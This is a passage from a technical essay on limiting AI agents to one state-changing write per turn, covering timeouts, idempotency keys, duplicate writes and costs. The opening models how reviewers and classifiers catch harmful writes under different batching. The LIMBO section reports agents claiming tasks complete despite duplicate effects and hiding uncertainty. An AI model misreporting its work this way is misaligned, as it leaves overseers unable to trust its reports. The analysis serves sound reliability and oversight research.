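The formula also assumes that the chance of noticing doesn't depend on how many writes the turn contains. That is doubtful, and the result changes a good deal with other assumptions:

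| Assumption | Harmful writes, one per turn | Harmful writes, four per turn |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer notices 20% of turns, whatever their size | 5 | 20 |
| Each write has its own 20% chance of giving the attack away | 5 | 6.8 |
| A long batch gets less attention, so the reviewer notices only 10% | 5 | 40 |
| More frequent reviews tire the reviewer, who notices 5% of single writes but 20% of batches | 20 | 20 |

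In the second row, a batch of four reveals the attack with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so the rule loses most of its advantage. It loses all of it in the last row. The figures in that row are invented, but the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study shows that a reviewer's attention can fall by that much.

An approval gate lets a reviewer see writes before they run. If each turn contains *k* harmful writes, and the reviewer has probability *d* of noticing something wrong, rejecting the whole turn and stopping the agent, the expected number of harmful writes that run is *k*(1 − *d*)/*d*. When *d* is 0.2 regardless of turn size, this gives 4 for single writes and 16 for batches of four. When the reviewer has a separate 20% chance of noticing each write, single writes still give 4, but batches give only 2.8. Batching is safer in that case because one suspicious write leads the reviewer to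 block the other three as well.

Improving review can reduce the damage more than allowing fewer writes per turn. With one write per turn and review after the fact, raising *d* from 13.6% (the rate for Anthropic's testers) to 89% (the rate for its classifier) would cut the expected number of harmful writes from 7.4 to 1.1. Going from four writes per turn to one, with *d* unchanged, would cut that number by at most a factor of four.

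These averages also assume that each turn gives the reviewer an independent chance to notice an attack. But a person or classifier that misses an attack once may well miss the next write of the same kind. If the reviewer notices half of all attacks with probability 35% per turn and the other half with probability 5%, the average is still 20%, but the expected number of harmful writes at one per turn rises from 5 to 11.4, because the hard-to-notice attacks last much longer. A cap on total writes or spending per task would limit those attacks even if nobody noticed them.

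## Recovering when a write fails or its outcome is unknown

A write can fail with a clear error, as when the shop refuses to cancel an order that has already shipped. Its outcome can also be unknown. If the connection drops while the assistant is placing the replacement order, the harness reports a timeout, and the order may or may not exist. Ordering again could charge the customer twice, but continuing without a retry could leave them without a jacket. The single-write rule reduces the number of uncertain writes, but it can't show whether an uncertain write took effect.

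### One uncertain write instead of several

Suppose the assistant requests the cancellation, the replacement and the email in one turn, and the connection drops before any result comes back. Each write may or may not have happened, so there are 2³ = 8 possible states, compared with two after a single write. For *k* writes, there are 2ᵏ.

| Cancelled? | Replacement placed? | Email sent? | Where this leaves the customer |
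|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The medium is still on order |
| Yes | No | No | Nothing on order yet |
| Yes | Yes | No | The large is on order, with no confirmation |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Everything is done |
| No | Yes | No | Two jackets on order |
| No | No | Yes | The medium is on order, and the email is false |
| No | Yes | Yes | Two jackets on order, and the email is false |
| Yes | No | Yes | Nothing on order, and the email is false |

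In the first four states, the assistant only has to resume where the work stopped. The last four need repairs, and three of them include an email that nobody can unsend. An agent that moves on only after each write succeeds can't reach the last four states. Serial execution also avoids them if the harness stops at the first missing result.

Three reliable lookups can tell all eight states apart, so the problem is usually easier than the number of states makes it look, though the lookups may not be reliable. If timeouts were independent and each write had a 5% chance of timing out, two or more of three writes would time out in only 0.7% of turns. But a dropped connection can affect the whole batch at once.

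Models also seem to have trouble interpreting mixed results. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) used simulated tools to test recovery from errors in parallel tool calls. On the easier of two levels, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 95% of tasks but scored 79% for diagnosing what had gone wrong and 55% for revising its plan. The test had no condition in which models made one call at a time, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from parallel calls.

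### The order of writes and undoing them

When a task fails partway, the agent may have to undo the steps that succeeded. *Designing Idempotent Write Operations for Business Agents*, a practitioner's post, recommends undoing completed steps in reverse order and leaving the action that is hardest to reverse until last. The email should therefore come after both changes to the orders.

It is less obvious which of the other two writes should go first. The shop can cancel a pending replacement but can't restore a cancelled order, so placing the replacement first is better when the large may be out of stock and the customer would then rather keep the medium. However, if the medium turns out to have shipped already, the assistant has to cancel the replacement before the warehouse ships that too, so cancelling the medium first is better when that is the step most likely to fail.

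Unknown outcomes make it riskier to undo a step. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restricts undoing a step while anything that depends on it exists or may still take effect. For example, suppose the replacement has gone through but the confirmation email has timed out. If the assistant cancels the replacement now, the customer may still receive the email.

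Under the single-write rule, only the latest step should be in doubt, so the agent can check whether it took effect and then undo the completed steps in reverse order. Each undo is also a write, so it takes its own turn and can time out.

### What agents do after a timeout

The rule makes an agent read each result before its next write, but the agent can't tell from a timeout whether the write took effect. Li built LIMBO, a simulated company with six services, to study what agents do next. The agents had tasks such as charging customers and emailing the finance team, and were told to perform every action exactly once. LIMBO injected twelve types of fault and kept a ledger of every effect, so a double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

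The study covered 25,930 episodes and nine models. For the six frontier models, the duplicate rate depended mostly on what had happened to the request:

| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the service reported a server error | Error 500 | 8% |
| It took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
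| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

In the first case, the frontier models nearly always checked whether the write had taken effect before retrying it, which is known as a read-back. Two weaker models did this less reliably and duplicated 18% of these writes.

The same check fails when the request is still on its way. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post an announcement on LinkedIn, but the request timed out. It listed the recent posts, found no announcement and posted again. The original post then appeared as well.

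All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still created a duplicate. Nearly all were using listings that lagged behind the service, and they had waited for the documented lag to pass. But they counted from the time of the error, when the original request had not yet taken effect.

When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check anything.

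An unreliable lookup can even be worse than none. Frontier models duplicated 13% of writes when they had no way to look them up, 28% when the lookup was always current and 31% when it lagged. Without a lookup, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who always knew the truth and answered within 15 minutes. Escalation may work less well in practice.

Agents rarely reported duplicates. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. A person reading these reports would have had little reason to look for one.

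LIMBO didn't compare one write per turn with several. Its basic harness accepted parallel calls and ran them in order. But the agents that repeated a timed-out write did so after reading the timeout, so these duplicates can also occur under the single-write rule.

### Why checking before a retry can't guarantee one execution

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what each choice leads to when a write has timed out and a lookup finds nothing. The table gives the number of times the write finally takes effect:

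| Agent's choice | The write never ran | It is still in flight | It ran, but the lookup is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with no key, or a new one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An idempotency key is an identifier that the client sends with a write so that the service carries out the write only once. Without one, an agent that doesn't know whether its write succeeded risks duplicating it by retrying or leaving it undone by not retrying.

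Li proves that better checking can't remove this problem. Consider a write that has no key and takes effect again if repeated, such as placing an order. It times out at time *t*₀, after which the request either never runs or runs after a further delay δ. Lookups may lag behind the true state by up to λ. Suppose the agent acts only on what it observes, and always completes the task within time *T* if the request never runs.

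1. In the first world, the agent can complete the task only by sending the write again, so it does this by *t*₀ + *T* at the latest.
2. In the second world, lookups reveal nothing before the original request runs. If δ is greater than *T* + λ, the agent has therefore seen exactly the same things in both worlds when it reaches the moment of resending.
3. It must then resend in the second world too. The original request also runs, so the write takes effect twice.

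Suppose the assistant always decides within five minutes whether to replace a missing order, and the list of orders lags by two minutes. If an order takes eight minutes to go through, the assistant reorders before the first order appears, and the customer gets two jackets. A more capable model can't avoid this, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent reasons.

The agent can handle an unknown outcome in two ways without changing the service. It can ask a person, which means giving up the guarantee of finishing. Or, if the service guarantees that no request takes longer than Δ, the agent can wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ and then check whether the write took effect. None of LIMBO's tools documented such a limit, and few real services do.

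Li measured how well waiting works when the harness assumes a limit on how long a late request can take. A run counted as an exactly-once success if the agent completed the task and no write took effect too many times. When every late request took 90 seconds, an assumed limit of 60 seconds gave 43% success and a limit of 120 seconds gave 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an assumed limit of one hour gave only 84%, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes.

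### Why idempotency keys can

The second proof requires the service to carry out the write for each key at most once and to answer any repeat with the original outcome. The agent sends the write with a key and, if no answer comes, resends it with the same key until one does. Every copy carries that key, including a delayed original or a second delivery by the network, so at most one copy takes effect. The answer shows that at least one did. For a batch that stops halfway, the proof also requires the service to resume where it left off.

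In LIMBO's original setup, only the billing service and one social platform accepted keys. When Li let every write that was unsafe to repeat accept a key, and changed nothing else, the duplicate rate across four models fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. Agents attached keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault.

None of the 432 late-request retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining failures came from two retries where the agent changed the key and from 56 where the first attempt had no key, 68% of which caused a duplicate. To prevent duplicates, an agent therefore has to include a key in its first attempt, before anything has gone wrong.

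#### What the service has to do

A key prevents duplicates only if the service supports it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on twelve workflows in which the reply to a write was lost. Blind retries duplicated effects in 53% of trials. Adding keys reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the twelve services supported them, though no duplicates occurred on those three. Keys for individual calls also worked badly when one call made several changes and failed partway through.

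The service must also reserve the key when the first request arrives. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, Retinraj (2026) simulated a service that checked only whether a request with the same key had already finished. A retry that arrived while the original was still pending could pass this check, and both requests would then take effect.

Services also delete old keys. In Liu and colleagues' example, the service keeps them for 24 hours, so if the assistant retries after a weekend, the service treats the request as new.

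#### Who should choose the key

Some models can fail to reuse the right key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and then showed it a second, invalid one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two larger models chose correctly every time, but a harness that assigns the keys itself doesn't depend on the model's choice.

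*Designing Idempotent Write Operations for Business Agents* recommends building the idempotency key from identifiers for the run, the step and the tool, and never from text the model wrote. A model may reword an email when it retries, which would change a key computed from the wording.

The single-write rule complicates this advice because any retry the model requests comes in a new turn, so a key that includes the turn number would change with each attempt. The harness needs one key for each intended action, however many turns the attempts take. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the same principle, that a retry reuses the identity of the original effect and new work gets a new key.

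Matching arguments can't show whether a request is a retry or a new write, since a customer may want two identical jackets. The model could mark the request as a retry, and if the harness allows only one unresolved write at a time, the retry must refer to that write. After a batch, the model would also have to identify which call it is retrying.

#### When the first attempt arrives late

Even a write that is safe to repeat can do harm if an old copy arrives late. Suppose the assistant changes a delivery address to the customer's office, receives a timeout, and retries successfully. The customer then asks for home delivery, and the assistant changes the address again. If the first request arrives now, it overwrites the home address and the parcel goes to the office.

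*Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026) tested this kind of interference on real tools and a database. In five of 15 selected database tests, a policy that relied only on each write being idempotent left the wrong final state. The Model Context Protocol's idempotent annotation describes the effect of repeating a call, but it doesn't cover another write between the attempts. A successful retry therefore doesn't show that the first attempt is over. Unless the service discards late copies by their key, the harness should find out what happened to the first attempt before it allows another change to the same address.

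### Retries the model never requested

A harness can break the single-write rule even when the model requests only one write. Many client libraries, the code through which a program calls a service, automatically resend a request that times out. The service may then receive the same write twice, although the harness counts one call and returns one result to the model.

Li tested a layer that retried timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors up to three times, and exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. The frontier models would usually have checked whether the write had gone through despite the error, but the layer resent it before they saw the error. A narrower policy that retried only when the service was too busy to accept the request did not cause this drop.

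A developer should turn off automatic retries for writes without a working idempotency key, or restrict them to errors that prove the write didn't run. Retries that reuse a valid key can stay on, since the repeated requests have no further effect.

A framework can also repeat a write when it resumes a paused workflow. *Stop Means Stop* reports that LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, so a write placed before the pause runs twice. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, and three of the other frameworks tested keep the completed work instead. A framework can also make a write's outcome unknown by reporting a timeout while the tool is still running and the write is about to take effect.

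### Preventing a duplicate and learning what happened

An idempotency key can prevent a second order without telling the agent whether the first one exists. The agent needs to know because the confirmation email has to include the order number. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, November 2026) separated these two problems in a fault-injection study.

Xu built a system that records each action before sending it and attaches a stable key. After a crash, the system queries the target service to find out what happened, a step called reconciliation. Xu tested the system by replaying 96 recorded model responses while injecting crashes and other faults, in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

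In 200 comparisons involving crashes and repeated requests, the full system caused no repeated effects, while each of three simpler versions caused 117. Xu then turned off reconciliation and kept the keys. Across 100 crashes that came after the write had taken effect, the system still caused no repeated effects, but it couldn't determine the outcome of any of the writes, whereas it determined all 100 with reconciliation on.

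With this protection, the full system handled only about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. It also would not mark an action as complete without a stored record, so when Xu made the storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The trials reused only 24 cases and one implementation, so they are better evidence that the two problems are separate than of how often either occurs.

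An earlier study, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, August 2026), tested a wrapper around an agent's tools. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper reads back the state to check whether the intended change is present. The check returns true, false or unknown, and the wrapper resends the write, with the same key, only if the result is false. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other.

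The comparison is biased in the wrapper's favor because the prompt told the unwrapped agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The study also used one small model, with 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method. Li tried a similar wrapper on stronger models and found almost no benefit, since those models already checked before retrying.

In a separate test by Mansoor and colleagues, checking alone completed about 80% of tasks with 20% duplicates, while checking followed by a retry completed 72% with 28% duplicates. The difference may be chance because there were so few runs, but each retry gives a faulty service another opportunity to fail.

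### A sequence for uncertain writes

A retry is justified, according to Liu and colleagues, if a valid key protects it, or if the agent has proof that the original ended without effect and can't take effect later. A lookup that finds nothing provides neither. Combined with the findings on read-backs, this gives the following sequence, which the harness can carry out itself:

```
choose a key for the action, and save both
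send the write with the key

while the outcome is unknown:
    if the time or retry limit is reached: escalate

    look for the effect
    if it is there:           report success, with the details
    if it is still pending:   wait
    if there is no sign of it:
        if the service honours the key, and the key is valid:
            resend the same write with the same key
        else if the service documents a maximum delay:
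            wait for that delay and the lookup's lag to pass,
            look again, and resend only if nothing is there
        else: escalate
```

The harness sends the idempotency key with the first attempt because a request delivered twice produces no error that could start the loop. Saving the key before sending lets the harness retrieve it after a crash.

If the key were fully reliable, the harness could resend the write without a lookup. But a lookup may show immediately whether the write succeeded, and it also protects against services that handle keys badly. In Retinraj's checks, a lookup that reported pending work could stop a retry from racing the original, but the race could still happen if the lookup wrongly reported nothing. The key and the lookup each cover some of the other's failures, but not all.

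While an outcome is unknown, the harness should hold back other writes, or it will soon have several uncertain ones again. This can be too strict, since waiting for one service can use up the time needed for another task. Zhu and colleagues therefore let an agent continue with independent work. A harness could also allow writes that share no resources with the uncertain one and don't depend on it.

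Recovery also depends on the model's instructions. Retinraj tested two OpenAI models on tasks that called for exactly one effect. When the first attempt had never taken effect, the models recovered correctly in only 39 of 576 episodes and left the work undone in the rest. After Retinraj explained that "exactly one" referred to the final effect, not the number of attempts, and added a recovery procedure, they succeeded in all 576. A prompt that allows one write per turn should likewise say that the model may retry a failed write in a later turn.

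Developers should also avoid telling the model that the harness can check more than it can. Li tested telling the model that a safeguard would verify the outcome before any identical retry. With GPT-6 Sol, escalations after late requests fell from 12% of episodes to 3%, but duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the safeguard couldn't detect requests in flight either.

In the jacket example, suppose the replacement order times out and the list of orders shows nothing. If the shop accepts keys, the harness sends the order again with the same key and receives the order number, whether or not the first attempt worked. The assistant can then write the email. If the shop doesn't accept keys and gives no maximum delay, the harness passes the order to a staff member, and the assistant tells the customer that it hasn't yet confirmed the replacement.

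If the email itself times out, the shop may reasonably prefer to risk sending it twice rather than interrupt its staff. Most email services don't accept keys, so the sequence would end with a person checking whether the message went out, and a second copy of an accurate confirmation does little harm.

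## What the rule costs in time and tokens

The single-write rule adds model responses, each of which takes time and requires the model to read the conversation again. The added time and tokens depend on how many writes the agent would otherwise have grouped into one turn. Lookups can still share a turn, so an agent that mostly looks things up keeps nearly all the speed of parallel calls.

### Extra turns and seconds

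Let *L* be the time the model needs for one response, and *tᵢ* the time that tool call *i* takes to run. An agent that makes *n* calls, one per turn, needs

*nL* + (*t*₁ + … + *tₙ*).

If the agent requests all *n* calls in one turn, it needs only *L* + max(*tᵢ*) when the harness runs them in parallel, or *L* + (*t*₁ + … + *tₙ*) when the harness runs them one after another.

Suppose an agent has to make nine independent lookups and then three writes that depend on them. Each response takes 4 seconds and each tool call 1 second. Under the one-call rule, the agent takes 12 turns of 5 seconds, or 60 seconds. If it groups the lookups into one turn and makes the writes one at a time, it takes four turns, or 20 seconds. If it groups the writes too, it takes two turns, or 10 seconds. Most of the delay under the one-call rule therefore comes from restricting lookups.

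If each of *w* writes takes *t* seconds, the single-write rule adds (*w* − 1)(*L* + *t*) compared with running them in parallel, which is 10 seconds here. Compared with running grouped writes serially, it adds (*w* − 1)*L*, or 8 seconds. The model's final reply adds 4 seconds to every total. Grouping saves somewhat less than the formulas suggest, because a response with nine calls takes longer to write than a response with one.

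Real turns can be much slower. In Lin and colleagues' web research runs, an agent making one call per turn averaged about 33 seconds a turn, including the time its tools took to run. At that speed, two extra turns add over a minute.

Grouped writes sometimes need repairs, but these rarely take enough turns to make the rule faster overall. With three writes, the rule is faster only if repairs average more than two turns per batch, counting the batches that need none. If one batch in ten goes wrong and takes four turns to fix, the average is only 0.4 turns. The rule therefore has to be justified by the harm it prevents.

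### Reading the conversation again

Most harnesses send the model the whole conversation with every request. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, give a formula for the total. If the fixed opening (instructions, tool descriptions and task) has *F* tokens and the conversation grows by *h* tokens per turn, then over *R* turns the model reads

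*X* = *RF* + *R*(*R* − 1)*h*/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) estimates that when each result adds about 1,000 tokens, the model receives about 63,000 tokens in total over a task with 7 tool calls and about 250,000 over one with 18. The longer task has 2.6 times as many calls but uses about four times as many tokens.

In runs that Zhou and colleagues recorded, an attempt at a task with 10% more turns than another attempt at the same task used about 14% to 16% more input tokens. Splitting the same calls over more turns should increase input tokens a little less, because each turn then adds less to the conversation.

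The table applies this to the example, assuming a 5,000-token opening and 500 tokens for each call and its result. It includes the request for the final reply but not any reasoning the model writes. The last column assumes that the provider caches text it has already processed and charges a tenth of the normal price when the next request repeats it.

| Arrangement | Time before the final reply | Input tokens read | Equivalent at full price, with caching |
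|---|---|---|---|
| One-call rule | 60 s | 104,000 | 20,300 |
| Grouped lookups, single writes | 20 s | 46,000 | 14,500 |
| Grouped lookups, grouped writes | 10 s | 25,500 | 12,450 |

Making the writes one at a time raises the input cost by 80% without caching and by 16% with it. The increase is smaller with caching because all three arrangements produce the same 11,000 tokens of new text, and the rest of the input is repeated. Prices vary between providers, and some charge extra for storing text. Caches also expire, so a turn that follows a long wait for a manager's approval may cost the full price.

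Caching works only while the start of the request stays the same, and the tool list usually sits there. If the harness offers only lookup tools at first and adds the write tools later, the provider usually has to process the start again. In the example, that adds at least 4,500 full-price tokens, more than twice what the single writes add.

Extra turns can also mean extra output, which providers usually charge more for than input. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent making several calls in one turn reasons once for all of them. If a model thinks at length before every write, the rule will therefore cost more than the table suggests.

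### One call per turn against several

*Small agents should know what their tools do* reports the closest controlled comparison between making several dependent calls per turn and making one. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B on examples of both, then ran it on their 498 simulated office tasks once each way.

| Average per task | Several dependent calls per turn | One call per turn |
|---|---|---|
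| Tasks solved | 99.4% | 100% |
| Turns containing a call | 1.25 | 2.11 |
| Model responses | 2.64 | 3.51 |
| Output tokens | 111 | 114 |

The grouped mode used 41% fewer turns with calls, 25% fewer model responses and 23% fewer prompt tokens. It saved almost no output tokens, probably because the trained model wrote little besides its calls and answers.

The difference in success is three tasks, but the scores were so close to the maximum that they left little room for a larger difference. On two harder sets of tasks, neither mode consistently scored higher. Four of the five trained versions of the model scored higher in the grouped mode on unfamiliar office tasks, but only two did in an online shop. No gap exceeded 2.6 points.

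The test provides even less evidence about grouping writes. The best solutions averaged about two calls, and Kovalenko and Redchych note two writes for only one of the nine kinds of office task, moving a meeting and emailing the people invited. The slower mode also restricted lookups, so a rule that limited only writes would keep part of the saving. The experiment measures the overhead of waiting fairly well, but waiting had little chance to be useful because the simulated tools didn't time out or fail at random, which left the model few surprises to learn from.

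### Gains that come from lookups

Studies of parallel calls often report large savings, but many of the calls are lookups, which the single-write rule leaves alone.

An early example is LLMCompiler, a 2024 system in which the model writes a graph of calls and the harness runs the independent ones at the same time. Guerin and Guerin cite its reported speed-up of up to 3.7 times over an agent making one call at a time, which was the usual baseline then. Current models already group calls, so comparing a new method with that baseline exaggerates what the method adds.

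Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Before each response, they sent the model a message stating how many calls to make. With one call per turn, the agent answered 66% of the questions correctly, and the run cost $102.50 and took about 1,523 seconds per question. With three calls per turn, it answered 68% correctly, while the cost fell 36% to $65.70 and the time fell 41% to about 904 seconds per question.

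Every call was a search or a page fetch, so a limit of one write per turn would have kept the entire saving, which a limit of one call per turn would have eliminated.

More calls per turn didn't always help. With a limit of 100 turns, accuracy was 68% at three calls per turn, 60% at five and 63% at eight, though with only 100 questions, differences of this size could be chance. Grouping calls also had mixed effects on open models. DeepSeek-V3.2 needed about a third fewer turns with three calls per turn, while a large Qwen model went from 18.5 turns to 52.1 and answered only three more questions.

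Yue and colleagues trained a small model, ParaAgent, to plan batches of calls. They tested it on ToolBench, which has 765 tasks and 3,583 programming interfaces, and counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. ParaAgent solved an average of 59.9% of tasks across three difficulty levels, compared with 55.5% for the best competing system, which used GPT-4.1. Across ToolBench and a smaller benchmark, ParaAgent averaged 3.74 turns per task and about two actions per turn, while the other systems took at most 1.1 actions per turn.

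Many of those actions were reads that searched for suitable tools. Yue and colleagues don't report how many of the other calls changed state, so their results don't show how much of the gain a single-write rule would remove.

Their other results suggest that grouping alone wasn't the cause. When they let untrained models make parallel calls, GPT-4.1 improved from 53.0% to 55.5%, but Qwen3-32B fell from 41.0% to 31.6%, and Qwen3-4B fell slightly. They also trained a version of ParaAgent without the reward for respecting dependencies. It used 3.52 turns instead of 3.76, but its single-attempt success rate on ToolBench was 5.1 points lower. Yue and colleagues suspect that it sometimes made dependent calls before their inputs were ready.

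### Where the cost is high and where it is low

The rule adds the most time and tokens when a task needs many similar, independent writes. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) contains 323 tasks that change the state of a simulated game, music service or meeting app. One request is to add the unavailable songs in a user's favourites. If there were thirty such songs, the tool added one at a time and each turn took 5 seconds, the rule would lengthen the job from 5 seconds to two and a half minutes. A batch tool would avoid the delay, but it has the drawbacks described earlier. An exception makes sense here because the agent would learn little from each result and a wrongly added song is easy to remove.

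Even short delays matter when someone is waiting on the phone. In the example with three writes, the caller waits 15 seconds for the writes instead of 5. The agent can report each result as it arrives, so the caller still hears the first after 5 seconds, but a caller who needs to know that all three changes worked must wait the full 15. A voice agent might therefore group writes that it can correct later and make only destructive ones one at a time.

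For a job that runs overnight, the extra tokens matter but the extra seconds hardly do. The rule adds no time or tokens when an agent only does research, and it adds little when the agent looks up a great deal before changing anything. Of the E-Bench tasks, 197 require the agent to collect a complete set of hidden data before it acts, and 207 contain steps that depend on earlier results. Even without the rule, the agent couldn't have made all the calls for those tasks in one turn, although it might have grouped some of the writes.

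Some models also take their main actions one at a time without being told to. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), models worked on 423 specifications, searching a mathematics library and submitting code. GPT-5.4 made three searches at once in 77% of the turns when it searched. No model submitted code twice in one turn, though the instructions didn't explicitly forbid it. As in the τ-bench runs described earlier, a single-write rule would have restricted little, although submitting code for checking isn't quite a write in the sense used here.

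### Whether longer runs add errors

A model can go wrong in any response, for instance by forgetting the remaining writes or stopping too soon. Suppose the chance is 0.5% per response and the agent never recovers. A two-turn run then succeeds 99% of the time, a four-turn run 98%, and a 31-turn run, enough for a lookup and thirty single writes, 86%. If the errors occur in individual calls instead, such as a mistyped song title, the risk over thirty calls is the same however the agent groups them.

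The evidence doesn't settle which picture is more accurate. Kovalenko and Redchych's model solved every office task when it worked one call at a time, but the tasks were short. In Zhou and colleagues' study, new instructions made DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash take about 20% more turns on command-line tasks, and its success rate fell by 2 to 11 points. A different set of new instructions made GPT-6-Luna take 23% more turns on nearly the same tasks, and its success rate rose by 6 points. The test had only 18 tasks, and the instructions changed more than the number of turns.

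Long runs can also fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Guerin and Guerin compared their system, which plans calls in advance, with a conventional agent that could make parallel calls. The conventional agent failed on two of ten long astronomy questions, and they attribute these failures to accumulated tool results. The single-write rule contributes little to this problem. In the earlier example, the conversation ends at 11,000 tokens under all three arrangements, because spreading the calls over more turns doesn't lengthen their results. Only the model's additional reasoning and any repeated requests take up more space.

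Limits on the number of turns are more likely to cause trouble. Guerin and Guerin's conventional agent stopped after 15 responses, and Kovalenko and Redchych allowed 12. Under either limit, an agent making thirty single writes would stop partway through the job, which can be worse than not starting. A developer who adds the rule should raise the limit or limit something other than turns, such as total spending.

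Each new turn also gives the model a chance to give up. Guerin and Guerin describe an agent that found a software package missing and asked the user what to do, whereas their own system looked for another way to get the answer. They count asking the user as a weakness, and for a calculation it probably is. But after a failed cancellation, asking the customer is often the better choice.

### No direct test so far

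No experiment found so far varies only the number of writes allowed per turn. The closest evidence comes incidentally from Zhou and colleagues' study of programs that rewrite an agent's instructions and keep the versions that seem to solve more tasks. Some of the rules these programs added told the agent to make one call at a time.

On AutomationBench, a set of simulated business workflows, the new instructions led agents to make almost no more than one write per turn, as a single-write rule would require. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept grouping its lookups but nearly stopped grouping its writes. The table covers three runs of each of 120 test tasks. The three-word instructions were "Solve the task."

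| Model | Instructions | Writes that shared a turn with another write | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Written by hand | 56% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Three rewritten versions | At most 0.3% | 41.7% to 44.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna | Three words | 58.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | Written by hand | 47.8% | 37.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | Two versions rewritten from the three words | 4.3% and 1.5% | 43.3% and 44.4% |

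DeepSeek's success rate showed only small declines, much smaller than the 8.4 points between its best and worst runs with the handwritten instructions. GPT-6-Luna's two rewritten versions beat the handwritten instructions by 6.1 and 7.2 points, slightly more than the 5.8 points between its own best and worst runs. One version mostly restated the handwritten advice about checking results, but added a rule to "perform mutations sequentially". Zhou and colleagues think making one write at a time probably caused the gain, but acknowledge that they can't separate this rule's effect from that of the others added with it.

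In the study, DeepSeek's rewritten instructions raised its input tokens on AutomationBench by about 19% on average. Zhou and colleagues recalculated the figure as if the agent had grouped its calls as densely as before, and the increase fell to about 8%. Most of that difference came from making writes one at a time. The rule therefore added roughly a tenth to the input tokens in work that is mostly changing records, and less to the bill if the provider discounts cached text.

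A direct test would give the same model the same tasks, prompt and tools in two conditions, let it group lookups in both, and have the harness hold back second writes in only one. Some of the tools would also have to return unexpected results. Detecting a 3-point change from a success rate of 45% with the usual 80% probability would take about 4,300 independent runs in each condition, compared with the 360 used for most rows of the table. Using the same tasks in both conditions would reduce that number.

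## Ways to allow several writes safely

The single-write rule adds a turn for every write, even when the result of the previous write gives the agent no new information. Other methods let an agent group its writes, or let several agents write at the same time, and rely on the harness to prevent or repair any damage. These methods guard against different failures, and a developer can use most of them together with the rule.

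### Calls that use each other's results

In the program mode of *Small agents should know what their tools do*, calls can refer to earlier results from the same turn. A reference can pick out one field of a result, or the same field from every item in a list, but it can't calculate or branch. Kovalenko and Redchych chose this restriction so that a program could work out which calls depend on each other. Their executor then handles the group in four steps:

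1. If a call refers to another call's result, the executor puts it after that call.
2. If a call writes a resource that a later call reads or writes, the executor keeps the two in that order. It judges this from the footprints that the tools declare.
3. It sorts the calls into levels, each depending only on earlier levels, and runs the calls within a level together.
4. It fills in each reference once the value exists, and returns one result per call to the model.

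The executor accepts a destructive call only in a turn that follows the user's confirmation.

Suppose the customer has confirmed the whole plan to cancel the medium jacket, order the large, and send an email with the new order number. The email includes that number, so it runs after the order. Whether the cancellation has to run before the order depends on their footprints. The new order has no identifier yet, so the ordering tool might declare that it writes to any order. That would conflict with the cancellation, so the cancellation would run first. If the tool declares that it writes only to the cart, the cancellation and the order run at the same time. At one second per call, the group takes two seconds if those two calls run together and three if they don't. Either way, it needs one model response instead of three.

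Now suppose the medium has already shipped. The cancellation returns an error, but the other two calls still run because neither uses its result. The executor's rules order the calls without making one conditional on another's success. The customer therefore gets a second jacket, and an email with the right order number but a false statement about the cancellation.

A developer could close this gap by giving the ordering tool an argument that identifies the order being replaced. The model would fill it with a reference to the identifier in the cancellation's result. If the cancellation failed, it would return no identifier, so the replacement couldn't run.

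The executor passes on values but can't change the plan, so it still wouldn't help if the cancellation succeeded and the refund came as store credit. The customer's confirmation wouldn't help either, because the customer agreed before anyone knew about the store credit.

Training can make a model more likely to group its calls. To produce training examples, Kovalenko and Redchych wrote an optimizer that takes an inefficient record of calls and, in program mode, packs them into as few turns as the dependencies and confirmations allow. It accepts the shorter version if a replay reaches the same final state. But a replay repeats the original results, so pausing to read a result that turned out as expected always looks unnecessary.

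### Undoing a write, or holding it back

A transaction is a group of actions that either takes effect as a whole or leaves no lasting effect. A database can keep a program's changes private until the program commits them, and discard them if it aborts. Most of an agent's tools act on outside services that don't keep changes private in this way. For each write, the harness must either run it now and reverse it later if the other work fails, or hold it back until the rest of the work has succeeded.

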